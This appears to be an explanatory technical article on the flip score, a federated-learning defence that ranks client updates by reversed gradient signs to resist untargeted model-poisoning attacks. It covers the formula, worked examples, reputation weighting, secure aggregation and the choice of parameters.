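# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning by reversed gradient signs: the flip score and its assumptions

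## Federated learning, poisoning attacks and the sign of an update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as people with phones or hospitals that will not pool their patients' records. Each owner runs part of the training on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models among the uses of federated learning.

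Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check how a participant computed its update, and someone who controls a few participants can send harmful updates on purpose. The flip score is a measure for detecting such updates from the signs of their numbers. Sharma, Chen and colleagues proposed it in *TESSERACT* (2021), and the same six researchers revised it in *FLAIR* (2023).

### One round of training

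McMahan, Moore and colleagues named federated learning and gave it its usual form in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Training proceeds in *rounds*. At the start of each round, the server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to all participants (*clients*) or a random sample of them. Each client uses its own data to work out how the parameters should change and returns that change, its *update*. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model.

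In the simplest version, FedSGD, each client takes one step of gradient descent. Let w be the current parameters and Fᵢ(w) the loss of client i, a number that is high when the model predicts that client's data badly. The gradient gᵢ = ∇Fᵢ(w) has one entry, or *coordinate*, per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. If client i holds nᵢ of the n training examples and η is the learning rate (the size of the step), the server computes

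w_new = w − η · Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) · gᵢ

In FedAvg, the version that McMahan and colleagues recommend, a client repeats the local step several times before sending an update. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 300 steps in one round. The extra local steps are meant to save bandwidth, since phones can easily do more computation but upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues report that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. However, when clients hold different kinds of data, many local passes may pull each client towards the best model for its own data and away from the best shared one, as *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) points out.

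The gradient and the update have opposite signs, because the gradient points towards higher loss and training moves the parameters the other way. The update of client i is Δᵢ = wᵢ − w, the client's new parameters minus the ones it received, so after a single local step Δᵢ = −η · gᵢ. If the gradient at some coordinate is +2 and η is 0.01, the update there is −0.02. Sharma and colleagues write the update as *plus* η times a "gradient", in effect using that name for the direction of lower loss. This does not affect their method, because it compares one update with another, and reversing both does not change where their signs agree. But an implementation that compared raw gradients with the last change to the model would count the coordinates that had not flipped instead of those that had.

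After 300 local steps, the update is the sum of steps taken from 300 slightly different models, so its sign at a coordinate may not be opposite to the gradient's sign at the model the client started from. In the experiments of both *TESSERACT* and *FLAIR*, every client takes one local step per round, on one batch of its data.

### Kinds of poisoning

Researchers call attacks on the training process *poisoning* and classify them by the attacker's goal and means. In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker wants to make the model useless by causing errors on any input. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants errors only on chosen inputs and good behaviour on the rest, so that nobody notices. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), count backdoors, where the model errs when the input carries a trigger, as a kind of targeted attack. The trigger may be a pattern that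 the attacker adds to the image or something already in the scene, such as stripes behind a car.

In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training data on some clients and lets training run normally on them. In *model poisoning*, the attacker writes the update directly, which gives far more freedom because the update need not be one that corrupted data could produce. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, found that data poisoning had limited success against servers that combined updates robustly, while their own model poisoning raised error rates substantially. The flip score is a defence against untargeted model poisoning.

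The word "flip" also appears in *label flipping*, a form of data poisoning. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) explains that the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, for instance by marking pictures of the digit 3 as 7, to degrade what the joint model learns about the attacked class. The resulting update is a real descent step on mislabelled data, and it may agree with honest updates at many coordinates. An attacker who flips gradient signs can leave the labels alone and reverse the direction of the update itself. Only this second kind of flipping enters the flip score directly, though label flipping can raise the score as a side effect. Sharma and colleagues report that their defence also removes the damage from label flipping on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

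### How servers resist bad updates

A plain average offers little protection against poisoned updates. If 99 clients send +0.01 at some coordinate and one sends −10, the average is about −0.09, so a single client has reversed its sign. Computer scientists call participants *Byzantine* if they may behave arbitrarily, through fault or malice, and have devised several Byzantine-robust rules for combining updates. In what follows, m is the number of clients, c is the number that are actually malicious, and c_max is the largest number of malicious clients that the server allows for.

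Several of the rules compare updates by distance. In *Krum*, the server sums the squared distances from each update to its m − c_max − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the smallest sum. A single extreme coordinate can distort these distances, so *Bulyan* applies Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then averages the values closest to the group's median in each coordinate. *FABA*, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, discards the update farthest from the mean and recomputes the mean, repeats this c_max times, and then averages the remaining updates.

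Other rules treat each coordinate separately. The *median* rule takes the middle value among the clients. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. It drops at least as many values at each end as there may be malicious clients.

Two more recent defences compare updates by the cosine of the angle between them. *FoolsGold* targets an attacker who runs many copies of one malicious client. The server gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to each other. In *FLTrust*, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and weights each client by how closely the direction of its update matches. Sharma and colleagues doubt that a server could obtain such a dataset, because the clients' data are private and differ from client to client. This concern is reasonable for phones, but perhaps less so for a consortium of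 hospitals that could agree on a public test set.

### Directed deviation attacks

The attacks that prompted the flip score were designed to get past these rules. In the attacks by Fang and colleagues, the attacker first estimates the sign of the change that each coordinate of the global model would undergo in a round without an attack. The estimate comes from the honest updates if the attacker can see them, and otherwise from honest training on the data of the clients under the attacker's control. The malicious clients then send updates that push each coordinate in the opposite direction, with magnitudes small enough for the server's rule to accept. One round does modest harm, but the deviations add up over successive rounds. Fang and colleagues designed one version against Krum and another against the trimmed mean. Sharma and colleagues call these versions Full-Krum and Full-Trim.

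Shejwalkar and Houmansadr kept the idea and improved the choice of magnitude. Their attacker averages honest updates, then adds the largest opposing vector that will go undetected. They also wrote versions for an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses. These versions keep the malicious update close to the honest ones, because they reasoned that any robust rule must tolerate updates there. The name *directed deviation attack* covers both families.

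Researchers disagree about how much the attacker must know. Fang and colleagues report that updates crafted against one aggregation rule can also harm a server that uses another, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that the Fang attacks have no noticeable impact when the attacker does not know the rule. The strongest versions of both groups' attacks assume that the attacker can see every honest client's update. Fang and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and use it to estimate the worst case.

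The assumed number of malicious clients also calls for caution. Defences in this field, including the flip score, are designed to work as long as malicious clients are not a majority. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 250 million devices to hold even a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. They consider shares of 0.1% or less realistic for such systems, and found that at those shares even plain averaging usually kept most of its accuracy. This is consistent with the example of the lone client that sends −10. If one client in 10,000 is malicious and the server draws 100 clients per round, a malicious client would appear in only about one round in a hundred, and the model could recover in the others. In a small federation of known organisations, two or three malicious members can make up a fifth of the total, but Shejwalkar and colleagues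 think contracts and professionally maintained software make such an attack unlikely too.

### Distance and sign

Honest updates vary considerably because each comes from a different sample of data. A robust aggregation rule has to tolerate this variation, so an attacker can hide a poisoned update within it.

Suppose there are 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a model with 10,000 parameters. At every coordinate, the honest values follow a bell curve around +0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, independently of the other coordinates, and every malicious client sends −0.01. Honest and malicious updates then both lie about 2 from the honest average (0.02 × √10,000). Two honest updates are about 2.8 apart, as are an honest and a malicious one. But the malicious updates are identical to each other, so under Krum they have the smallest distance totals and the server adopts one of them as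 the new direction. The trimmed mean reduces the attacker's gain but doesn't eliminate it. About 13 of the 80 honest values at a coordinate fall below −0.01, so when the server cuts the 20 lowest values, it removes those 13 and only 7 malicious ones. The remaining 13 malicious values lower the average.

Signs separate malicious and honest updates much better. If every coordinate of the global model increased in the previous round, a malicious update now has the opposite sign at all 10,000 coordinates, and an honest one at about 31 per cent of them. Sharma and colleagues argue that earlier rules fail because none robustly uses a change in direction to recognise malicious updates. FLTrust comes closest, but it compares updates with the server's own data rather than with the previous round.

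The 31 per cent is a concern, though, because noise alone makes honest clients reverse signs too, and some of their reversals are large. The flip score weights each reversal by its squared size, which gives a malicious client in this example a score of 1.0 and a typical honest client about 0.84. That gap is enough to rank the malicious clients at the top here, where the noise is independent and all honest clients draw from the same distribution. Small differences between clients would be enough to close it.

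### From TESSERACT to FLAIR

Sharma and colleagues, at Purdue University, released *TESSERACT* as a preprint in October 2021 and presented *FLAIR* at the ACM AsiaCCS security conference in Melbourne in July 2023. *FLAIR* does not cite the preprint, but its algorithm is essentially the same and it reuses the main table of results with the defence renamed, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The later paper mostly adds further tests against the attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, against a better-informed attacker, with more malicious clients, and with data spread more or less evenly.

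*TESSERACT* presents the flip score as a defence against the attack of Fang and colleagues. *FLAIR* also makes a broader claim, calling it "secure by design against any possible untargeted model poisoning attack". It argues that an attacker who wants to drive a model away from its optimum must reverse the direction of its parameters, through many clients at once. The experiments test directed deviation attacks, adaptive variants of them and label flipping, which are far fewer attacks than the claim covers.

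When honest clients train with a small learning rate, the model changes only a little in each round, so the large coordinates of their updates should mostly keep the signs of the previous global update. The flip score measures how much a client's update reverses these signs, and an unusually high score is suspect. An unusually low score is also suspect because the previous global update may have been poisoned, in which case only a colluding client would continue in that direction.

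In the slides for their talk on *FLAIR*, Sharma, Chen and colleagues add that this intuition requires the loss to be smooth, at least around the current model. The paper lists this condition among the assumptions of its convergence proof. Without smoothness, even a short step can lead to a point where the gradient has a completely different direction.

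## How the flip score is computed

To score a client, the server finds the coordinates where the client's update has a different sign from the last change to the global model. It squares the client's values at those coordinates and adds them up. In *FLAIR*, Sharma and colleagues write the score of client i in round t+1 as

FSᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ (ΔLMᵢ(t+1, j))² × [sign(ΔLMᵢ(t+1, j)) ≠ s_g(t, j)]

- j runs over the model's trainable parameters, which the paper numbers from 0 to |P| − 1.
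- ΔLMᵢ(t+1, j) is the client's update at coordinate j. It equals LMᵢ(t+1, j) − GM(t, j), where LM stands for the client's *local model* and GM for the *global model*.
- s_g(t, j) is the reference direction at coordinate j, the sign of GM(t, j) − GM(t−1, j). It is +1 if the global parameter rose in the last round, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same.
- The square bracket equals 1 if the two signs differ and 0 if they agree.

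The formulas in *TESSERACT* and *FLAIR* describe the same computation, although *TESSERACT* uses the gradient ∇LMᵢ where *FLAIR* uses the update. The pseudocode in *TESSERACT* adds the averaged "gradients" directly to the global model, so they must already include the learning rate. Otherwise, the scores from the two formulas would differ by a factor of the squared learning rate.

The reference direction comes from the global model and is the same for all clients. If each client were compared with its own previous update instead, a malicious client that pushed the same way in every round would always score zero. A shared reference also works for clients that sat out the last round, and the server does not have to store an old update for each client. However, the reference keeps only the sign of each parameter's change. A parameter that rose by a millionth in the last round has the same reference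 sign as one that rose by a tenth, even though the sign of the smaller change may be little more than chance.

### An example with five clients

Suppose that a model has five parameters and that in the last round the first, second and fourth rose while the third and fifth fell. The reference direction is then (+, +, −, +, −). Five clients send these updates (the last three columns come up further below):

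| Client | Update | Flips | Flip score | Squared length | Flipped share | Cosine with reference signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.1, −0.2) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.029 | 0.77 |
| B | (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.105 | 0.51 |
| C | (−0.3, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 | −0.95 |
| D | (0.5, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04, 0.04) | 4 | 0.0064 | 0.26 | 0.025 | 0.30 |
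| E | (1.2, 0.6, −0.9, −0.3, −0.6) | 1 | 0.09 | 3.06 | 0.029 | 0.77 |

Client A's update differs in sign from the reference only at the fourth coordinate, where its value is −0.1, so its score is (−0.1)² = 0.01. Client B's update differs in sign at the second and fifth coordinates, where its values have magnitude 0.1, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Client C's update has the opposite sign at every coordinate, so its score is the sum of all its squared values, 0.27.

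Client D reverses four of the five signs, but each reversed value is only 0.04, so it scores 4 × 0.0016 = 0.0064, the lowest of all. A simple count of flips would have ranked D just below C. Client E sends A's update multiplied by three, so it has the same single flip as A but nine times the score.

Sharma and colleagues note that a high score can come from many flips, a few large ones, or both. Squaring gives large flips much more influence, so one coordinate reversed by 0.1 adds as much as a hundred coordinates reversed by 0.01. This fits the reasoning behind the score, since a tiny disturbance can change the sign of coordinates near zero. However, a client can reverse most of its coordinates and still have an unremarkable score if the values there are small enough, as D does.

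### Why the server ranks clients

Multiplying a client's update by k multiplies its flip score by k². After a single local step, the update is proportional to the learning rate, so the score is proportional to the learning rate squared. Sharma and colleagues conclude that only the ranking of clients within a round is informative, and set no fixed threshold.

A threshold would be hard to choose because the score depends on the learning rate, which varies widely in the paper's experiments. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, the learning rate climbs from zero to 0.1 over the first quarter of training and then slowly returns to zero. If a client's gradient stayed the same, its score would be a hundred times higher at a rate of 0.1 than at 0.01. A threshold suited to the peak rate would therefore flag almost no clients near the end of training.

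The server sorts the scores and lowers the reputation of the clients at both ends. When the model settles and updates shrink, all scores fall together, so no client stands out. Sharma and colleagues add that a model sometimes needs to leave a local minimum, a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best available. If most clients' updates support the move, the median score rises with them and the server allows it.

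Ranking only removes differences of scale that all clients share. E's update points in the same direction as A's, yet E has the second-highest score, well above B's, even though B reverses a larger part of its update. An honest client could be in E's position if its device uses a higher learning rate, or if the model fits its data badly and the gradients are large. An attacker can also choose the scale of an update. Since the formula adds up the squares over the whole network, the layers with the largest updates can largely determine the ranking.

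### Dividing by the size of the update

Dividing the flip score by the update's squared length, the sum of the squares of *all* its coordinates, would remove the effect of scale. The result, the *flipped share*, is the fraction of the squared length that comes from reversed coordinates. Neither *TESSERACT* nor *FLAIR* divides the score this way.

In the example, the division gives A and E the same value, 0.029, and moves B up to second place behind C. This could change which clients lose reputation. With five clients, the server may assume at most two are malicious, because c_max must be less than half of m. The two highest flip scores belong to C and E, but the two highest flipped shares belong to C and B. D ranks last on both measures. Dividing by the total does not raise its rank, because its reversed values are small compared with the rest of its update.

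The division would also remove the effect of an update's size. If A multiplied its update by 1,000, its flip score would rise from 0.01 to 10,000 and put it at the top of the ranking. Its flipped share would stay at 0.029, even though the update would dominate the average. A server that used the share would therefore need a separate limit on length. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server rescales every client's update to the length of an update that it computes itself, so no client gains influence from size alone.

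*FLTrust* measures direction by *cosine similarity*. The cosine of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Like the flipped share, it does not change when a client rescales its update by a positive number.

The cosine and the flip score treat agreement differently. In the cosine, coordinates that agree offset coordinates that do not. In the flip score they add nothing, so a client cannot lower its score by agreeing more strongly elsewhere. (It can lower its flipped share that way, because the total grows while the reversed part stays the same.)

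The last column of the table gives each client's cosine with the reference signs, written as a vector of +1s and −1s. D has the lowest flip score but the second-lowest cosine. The cosine's numerator uses absolute values, so D's four reversals count for 0.16 against an agreement of 0.5. The flip score squares the values, so the reversals count for only 0.0064 against 0.25. Whether the flip score or the cosine better describes D depends on whether small reversals are noise or part of an attack, which can't be determined from either number.

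If the reference had the same absolute value as the client's update at every coordinate, the cosine would equal 1 − 2 × the flipped share, and a share of one half would correspond to a right angle. In general the absolute values differ. A cosine with the full previous update would give more weight to the parameters that moved most in that update, whereas the flip score discards how far each parameter moved.

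The choice of reference matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Cao and colleagues compare each client's update with the server's own update from the same round and give no weight to clients with a negative cosine. Their reference is current and clients cannot tamper with it, but someone has to collect clean data to compute it. Cao and colleagues say that about 100 examples can be enough if they resemble the overall training data. The flip score needs no such dataset, but its reference is one round old and comes from the same clients that the server is judging.

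### The first round

The first round has no previous global update, so Sharma and colleagues start with a reference of zeros. Every coordinate of this reference has sign 0, so every non-zero coordinate of the update counts as a flip and the score equals the update's squared length.

Direction therefore plays no part in the first ranking, and an update and its exact opposite receive the same score. If the five clients above sent their updates in the first round, the order from lowest to highest would be B, D, C, A, E. Client C, which reverses everything the reference would later say, sits exactly at the median. (The flipped share would be even less useful here, since it would be 1 for everybody.)

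The text of *FLAIR* then treats the m − 2c_max clients nearest the median as benign and uses the mean of their updates to set the reference for the second round. The pseudocode instead uses a weighted average of all clients. Sharma and colleagues expect the reference to point in the honest direction as long as at most c_max clients are malicious.

This is plausible when c_max is small. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and c_max set to 20, the middle group has 60 members, and at least 40 of them are honest. With 45 malicious clients and c_max set to 45, the middle group has only ten members, and malicious clients that send updates of average length could fill it. The second round would then begin with a poisoned reference, which is one reason the server also penalises low scores.

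Zeros can also appear in the reference later, at any parameter that did not change in the previous round. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that networks for predicting the next word commonly contain parameters whose gradient is non-zero only when a particular word occurs. If nobody typed that word in the previous round, the reference is zero at that parameter. When a client next types the word, the client's whole value there counts as a flip, whatever its sign. With thousands of clients per round, this should affect only rare words, but in a small federation it could raise the scores of people with an unusual vocabulary.

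### Cost

The server scores a client in one pass over its update. At each coordinate, it compares two signs and, if they differ, squares a number and adds the result to a total. The models in *FLAIR* have between 140,000 and 6.6 million parameters. For the largest, with 35 clients, the server makes about 231 million comparisons per round, which is little work compared with computing the gradients, and the clients do none of it.

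Krum scales worse than the flip score because it measures the distance between every pair of client updates. With 100 clients, Krum needs 4,950 distances, while the flip score method needs only 100 scores. Cao and colleagues cite this as one reason Krum requires too much computation for large numbers of clients.

The ranking requires the server to score every update before weighting any, so it must keep them all in memory until the last one arrives. For the 35 clients and 6.6 million parameters above, the updates take up about 0.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

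### Why the server must see each update

The server also has to read every client's individual update, which rules out *secure aggregation*, a family of protocols that let the server learn only the sum of all updates. Clients can still encrypt their updates in transit, because the server can decrypt what it receives.

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, clients first convert their updates to whole numbers between 0 and a limit R. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. All arithmetic wraps around at R, like hours on a clock. Suppose R is 16, two clients hold the values 3 and 5, and their mask is 9. The first sends 3 + 9 = 12, and the second sends 5 − 9 = −4, which wraps around to 12. The server adds these and gets 24, which wraps around to 8, the correct sum. Each message alone looks like a random number. Further steps let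 the server recover the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop out.

The server could still work out the reference direction from such sums, since that direction depends only on the global model. But it could not compute any flip scores, because neither the sign nor the size of a masked value gives any information about the original. Clients could compute their own scores because they also receive the global model, but a malicious client could report any number.

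In the word-prediction example, anyone who sees a client's update can tell from its non-zero entries which words the user recently typed. Under secure aggregation, the server learns only that at least one user typed each word.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the flip score only on unencrypted updates. They argue that encryption matters less when the clients are phones and similar devices, because it takes too much computation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the work they cite for it concerns homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues also consider that kind of encryption very computationally demanding, but they designed their masks to protect updates from phones. With these masks, 1,024 users and updates of about a million entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without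 protection.

It may be possible to keep updates private and still check them to some extent. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), each client splits its update into shares, pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. It distributes these among the other clients with a cryptographic proof that the update satisfies a public rule. The other clients help verify the proof, and the server learns only whether the update passed. The clients then add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the sum. With 100 clients, 10 per cent of them malicious, a training round on MNIST took 2.4 seconds.

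A rule such as "the flip score must be below 0.1" would in principle suit this system, because the reference direction is public and each client's score depends only on that direction and the client's own update. However, *FLAIR* has no fixed limit and instead ranks clients by their scores, which a server cannot do if it receives only pass or fail results. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that every honest update satisfies the rule, whereas *FLAIR* singles out 2c_max clients in every round, even if all clients are honest.

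Another difficulty is the amount of computation, which for each client grows with the product of the number of parameters, the number of clients and the number of malicious clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran their timing tests with 1,000 entries per update by default, and they shorten longer updates by *random projection*, which replaces the original coordinates with a smaller number of random mixtures of them. Several kinds of check still work on the shortened updates, but the flip score would not, because the signs of the mixtures are not the signs of individual parameters.

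## How scores become client weights

A flip score covers one client in one round. The server ranks the clients by score, adjusts each client's *reputation* (a running total) and converts the reputations into weights, which determine how much each client contributes to the next global update.

### Why both ends of the ranking lose reputation

Sharma and colleagues base the ranking rule on an experiment with MNIST. They trained a small neural network for 500 rounds with 80 honest and 20 malicious clients and plotted the average flip score of each group. All 100 clients sent updates, but the server used updates from only one group.

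When the server averaged only the honest updates, the malicious clients scored high. When it averaged only the malicious updates, the honest clients scored high, because their gradients pointed back towards lower loss.

A server that penalised only high scores would therefore work until a poisoned update got through, and would then penalise honest clients just when their updates were needed to repair the model. To avoid this, the server penalises the c_max clients with the highest scores and the c_max clients with the lowest. In their slides, Sharma and colleagues add that penalising only high scores might penalise honest clients whose large updates help the model leave a local minimum. But the two-sided rule also penalises the highest scores, so it doesn't protect those clients either.

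The experiment covers only the two extremes. In real training under attack, the global update mixes honest and malicious contributions, and malicious clients could receive intermediate scores. Group averages also don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap.

The second, lower cut makes honest clients lose reputation. With 100 clients and c_max set to 20, the server penalises 40 clients per round, so at least 20 honest ones lose reputation even if it catches every attacker. Sharma and colleagues accept that the upper cut alone would be enough if the server had trusted data for comparison. They think it could also be enough without such data, as long as c does not exceed c_max, but they keep the lower cut as a precaution against attackers who know the defence.

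### The algorithm

In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes every client's flip score and sorts the clients by it.
2. It multiplies every client's old reputation by a decay factor d, which is 0.99 in all the experiments. Reputations start at zero.
3. It subtracts 1 − 2c_max/m from the reputation of the c_max clients at each end of the ranking, and adds 2c_max/m to everyone else's.
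4. It converts the reputations RSᵢ into weights with the *softmax* function, weightᵢ = exp(RSᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(RSⱼ). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
5. It adds the weighted average of the updates to the model. The signs of this average become the reference direction for the next round.

The server adjusts the reputations before it averages the updates, so a penalty takes effect immediately. The size of the penalty depends only on whether the client's score is among the c_max highest or c_max lowest, not on how extreme the score is.

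Suppose that only C is malicious among the same five clients, A to E, and that all reputations are zero. With c_max = 1, the penalty is 0.6 and the reward is 0.4. C has the highest flip score and D the lowest, so the server penalises both.

| Client | Flip score | Reputation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.0064 | −0.6 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.01 | +0.4 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.02 | +0.4 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.09 | +0.4 | 0.27 |
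| C | 0.27 | −0.6 | 0.10 |

The weight of the malicious client, C, falls from 0.2 under a plain average to 0.10, but so does D's. If the same ranking were repeated in the next round, C and D would each have a weight of 0.04 and the other three clients 0.31 each.

Weights do not limit the size of an update. E has the same weight as A but sends an update three times as long, so E supplies about 61 per cent of the change in the first parameter. Unlike FedAvg's weights, these also do not depend on how much data a client holds.

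Sharma and colleagues note that a server could instead drop the suspicious clients and combine the remaining updates by any rule. Their experiments with the defence use the softmax weights.

### What the penalty and the reward achieve

Sharma and colleagues chose the two amounts so that a client's expected reputation is zero if its place in the ranking is random. Let e = 2c_max/m be the share of clients that the server penalises. A randomly ranked client loses 1 − e with probability e and gains e with probability 1 − e, so its expected change in a round is

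−e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 0

Decay does not alter this, because it only multiplies earlier changes whose expected value is also zero.

Decay limits a client's reputation. The reputation would approach −(1 − e)/(1 − d) if the server penalised the client in every round, and e/(1 − d) if the server always rewarded it. With 100 clients, c_max = 20 and d = 0.99, these limits are −60 and +40.

If every client takes part in every round, the zero expectation has no effect on the weights. Reward and penalty differ by 1 whatever c_max is, so each client's reputation is an amount shared by all clients minus the number of penalties that client has received, with older penalties counting for less. Softmax cancels the shared amount, since adding the same number to every reputation doesn't change the weights. A server that gave no rewards and subtracted 1 for each penalty would therefore get identical weights.

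This also affects Sharma and colleagues' argument that recovery is harder when c_max is below m/4, because the penalty is then larger than the reward. (*TESSERACT* mistakenly gave the condition as c_max below m/2.) Their argument holds for the reputation itself, but a penalised client regains *weight* only by closing the gap between its reputation and the others', and decay shrinks that gap by 1 per cent per round, whatever the reward. The sizes of the reward and penalty would matter if the server excluded clients with negative reputations, or if new clients joined with a reputation of zero.

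*TESSERACT* halves all reputations if one grows so large that its exponential exceeds what the computer can store. Halving changes the relative weights of the clients. A malicious client whose reputation is 10 below an honest client's has about 1/22,000 of the honest client's weight. After halving, the gap is 5 and the fraction is about 1/150. Subtracting the largest reputation from all of them would prevent the overflow without changing the weights.

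### How quickly constant attackers lose influence

Neither paper calculates how fast the weights separate, but the formulas allow an estimate. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are malicious, c_max is 20, and the malicious clients occupy one end of the ranking in every round. The other 20 penalties then fall on the 80 honest clients. If they fall at random, each honest client is penalized in about a quarter of the rounds.

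The malicious clients together hold about 9.8 per cent of the weight after the first round, 4.6 after the second, 2.1 after the third and 1.0 after the fourth, compared with 20 per cent under plain averaging. After ten rounds, a malicious client has a reputation of −5.7 and the average honest client has +1.4. This gap of about 7.2 gives the malicious client less than a thousandth of a typical honest client's weight.

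This is fast compared with the 500 to 2,000 training rounds in the experiments. An attacker whose clients always rank at one end would have only a few rounds to build up the small deviations that a directed deviation attack relies on.

### How weight collects on a few honest clients

Softmax also magnifies differences between honest clients. Even if they are interchangeable, some will receive fewer penalties than others by chance. If a quarter of rounds end in a penalty, each round adds 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to the variance of a client's reputation. With a decay factor of 0.99, that variance settles at 0.1875/(1 − 0.99²), or about 9.4, a standard deviation of about 3.1.

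A client whose score is one standard deviation above the average has about 22 times the weight of an average client. Among 80 honest clients, the one that happens to score highest would typically hold around two-fifths of all the weight, and the top five around four-fifths. The weighted average would then be about as noisy as a plain average over four clients. On MNIST, where each client uses a batch of 32 images, that is equivalent to using about 130 images per round, although the honest clients have processed 2,560.

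The leaders also change slowly, because a penalty still counts for more than a third of its original value after 100 rounds. For long stretches, the model would learn mainly from a few clients' data. The zero expectation does not prevent this, since clients with the same expected reputation can have very different reputations at any time.

Sharma and colleagues measured something related. For MNIST, they report the fraction of clients in each group with a weight above 0.0001, averaged over 500 rounds:

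| Defence | Honest, no attack | Honest, Full-Trim | Malicious, Full-Trim | Honest, Full-Krum | Malicious, Full-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| FLTrust | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Flip score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

They conclude that FoolsGold and FLTrust shut out many honest clients, while the flip score keeps most of them and removes nearly all the malicious ones. The conclusion about the flip score is well supported. In the estimate above, constant attackers would fall below the threshold in the sixth round, which agrees closely with the 0.00 for Full-Trim. The 0.08 for Full-Krum is equivalent to all 20 malicious clients staying above the threshold for 40 rounds, so some must have escaped penalties for a while.

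The evidence that honest clients really contribute is weaker. An equal share among 100 clients is 0.01, and a client passes the threshold with a hundredth of that. The model of interchangeable clients, in which five clients hold most of the weight, puts roughly 70 per cent of honest clients above the threshold during an attack. This is close to the reported 0.75 and 0.63, so the table is compatible with a heavy concentration of weight. Without an attack, the model gives only about 55 per cent, well below the reported 0.75, so the real penalties were not entirely random. Neither paper reports the weight of the largest few clients, which would show whether the weight was in fact concentrated.

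### Choosing the decay factor

The decay factor d determines how long a penalty lasts. According to Sharma and colleagues, if d is too small, reputations stay close together and a malicious client keeps considerable weight even when the server detects it every time. If d is close to 1, that weight falls almost to zero, but a wrongly penalised client takes a long time to recover. They chose 0.99 to be conservative and let users set their own value.

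The estimates below again assume 100 clients, 20 of them malicious and attacking constantly, and c_max = 20. The third column compares a malicious client with a typical honest one after many rounds. The last column shows how long a client that stopped attacking would need to regain a tenth of a typical honest client's weight.

| Decay factor | Limits of reputation | Malicious client's relative weight | Spread of honest reputations | Rounds to regain a tenth |
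|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.2 to +0.8 | 0.22 | 0.5 | never below a tenth |
| 0.9 | −6 to +4 | 0.0006 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 0.99 | −60 to +40 | practically 0 | 3.1 | 347 |

Against constant attackers, 0.9 looks like the better choice. It reduces their weight to about 1/1,800 of a typical honest client's and leaves the honest weights much more even. With 0.99, a client that the server has consistently penalised could behave well for most of a 500-round training run and still have very little weight.

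A long memory is more useful against attackers that are harder to recognise. If the server penalised malicious clients in 60 per cent of rounds and honest ones in 35 per cent, the average gap in reputation would grow to 25 with a decay factor of 0.99, but only to 2.5 with 0.9. With the lower factor, a malicious client would keep about 8 per cent of a typical honest client's weight. Sharma and colleagues report results only for 0.99, so their experiments can't show which value is best.

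Other reputation systems rely less on a single measure. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) criticises defences that use static thresholds and sort clients into good and bad. Its score combines several signals, including how consistently a client performs and whether its updates are statistical anomalies. The flip score method has no fixed threshold and uses continuous weights, but it still gives each client one of only two verdicts per round.

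### Choosing c_max

The server does not know how many clients are malicious, and *FLAIR* gives no method for estimating the number. In the experiments, c_max, the number of attackers the defence allows for, equals the true number c. Sharma and colleagues call this the extreme case because the defence allows for no more attackers than are present, but it also means that the server's guess is exactly right.

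In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analyse how a wrong guess of the number of malicious clients affects rules that combine the updates of a single round. They measure error as the squared distance between the combined update and the average of the honest updates, relative to how much the honest updates vary. If the server guesses too low, this error has no limit for some rules. The trimmed mean is one of them, because it removes a set number of extreme values and averages in any that remain. If the server guesses too high, the best achievable error is proportional to c_max/(m − c − c_max), where m is the number of clients, c is the number of malicious clients, and c_max is the server's guess of c. With 100 clients and 20 malicious ones, this ratio is 0.33 for c_max = 20 and 1 for c_max = 40.

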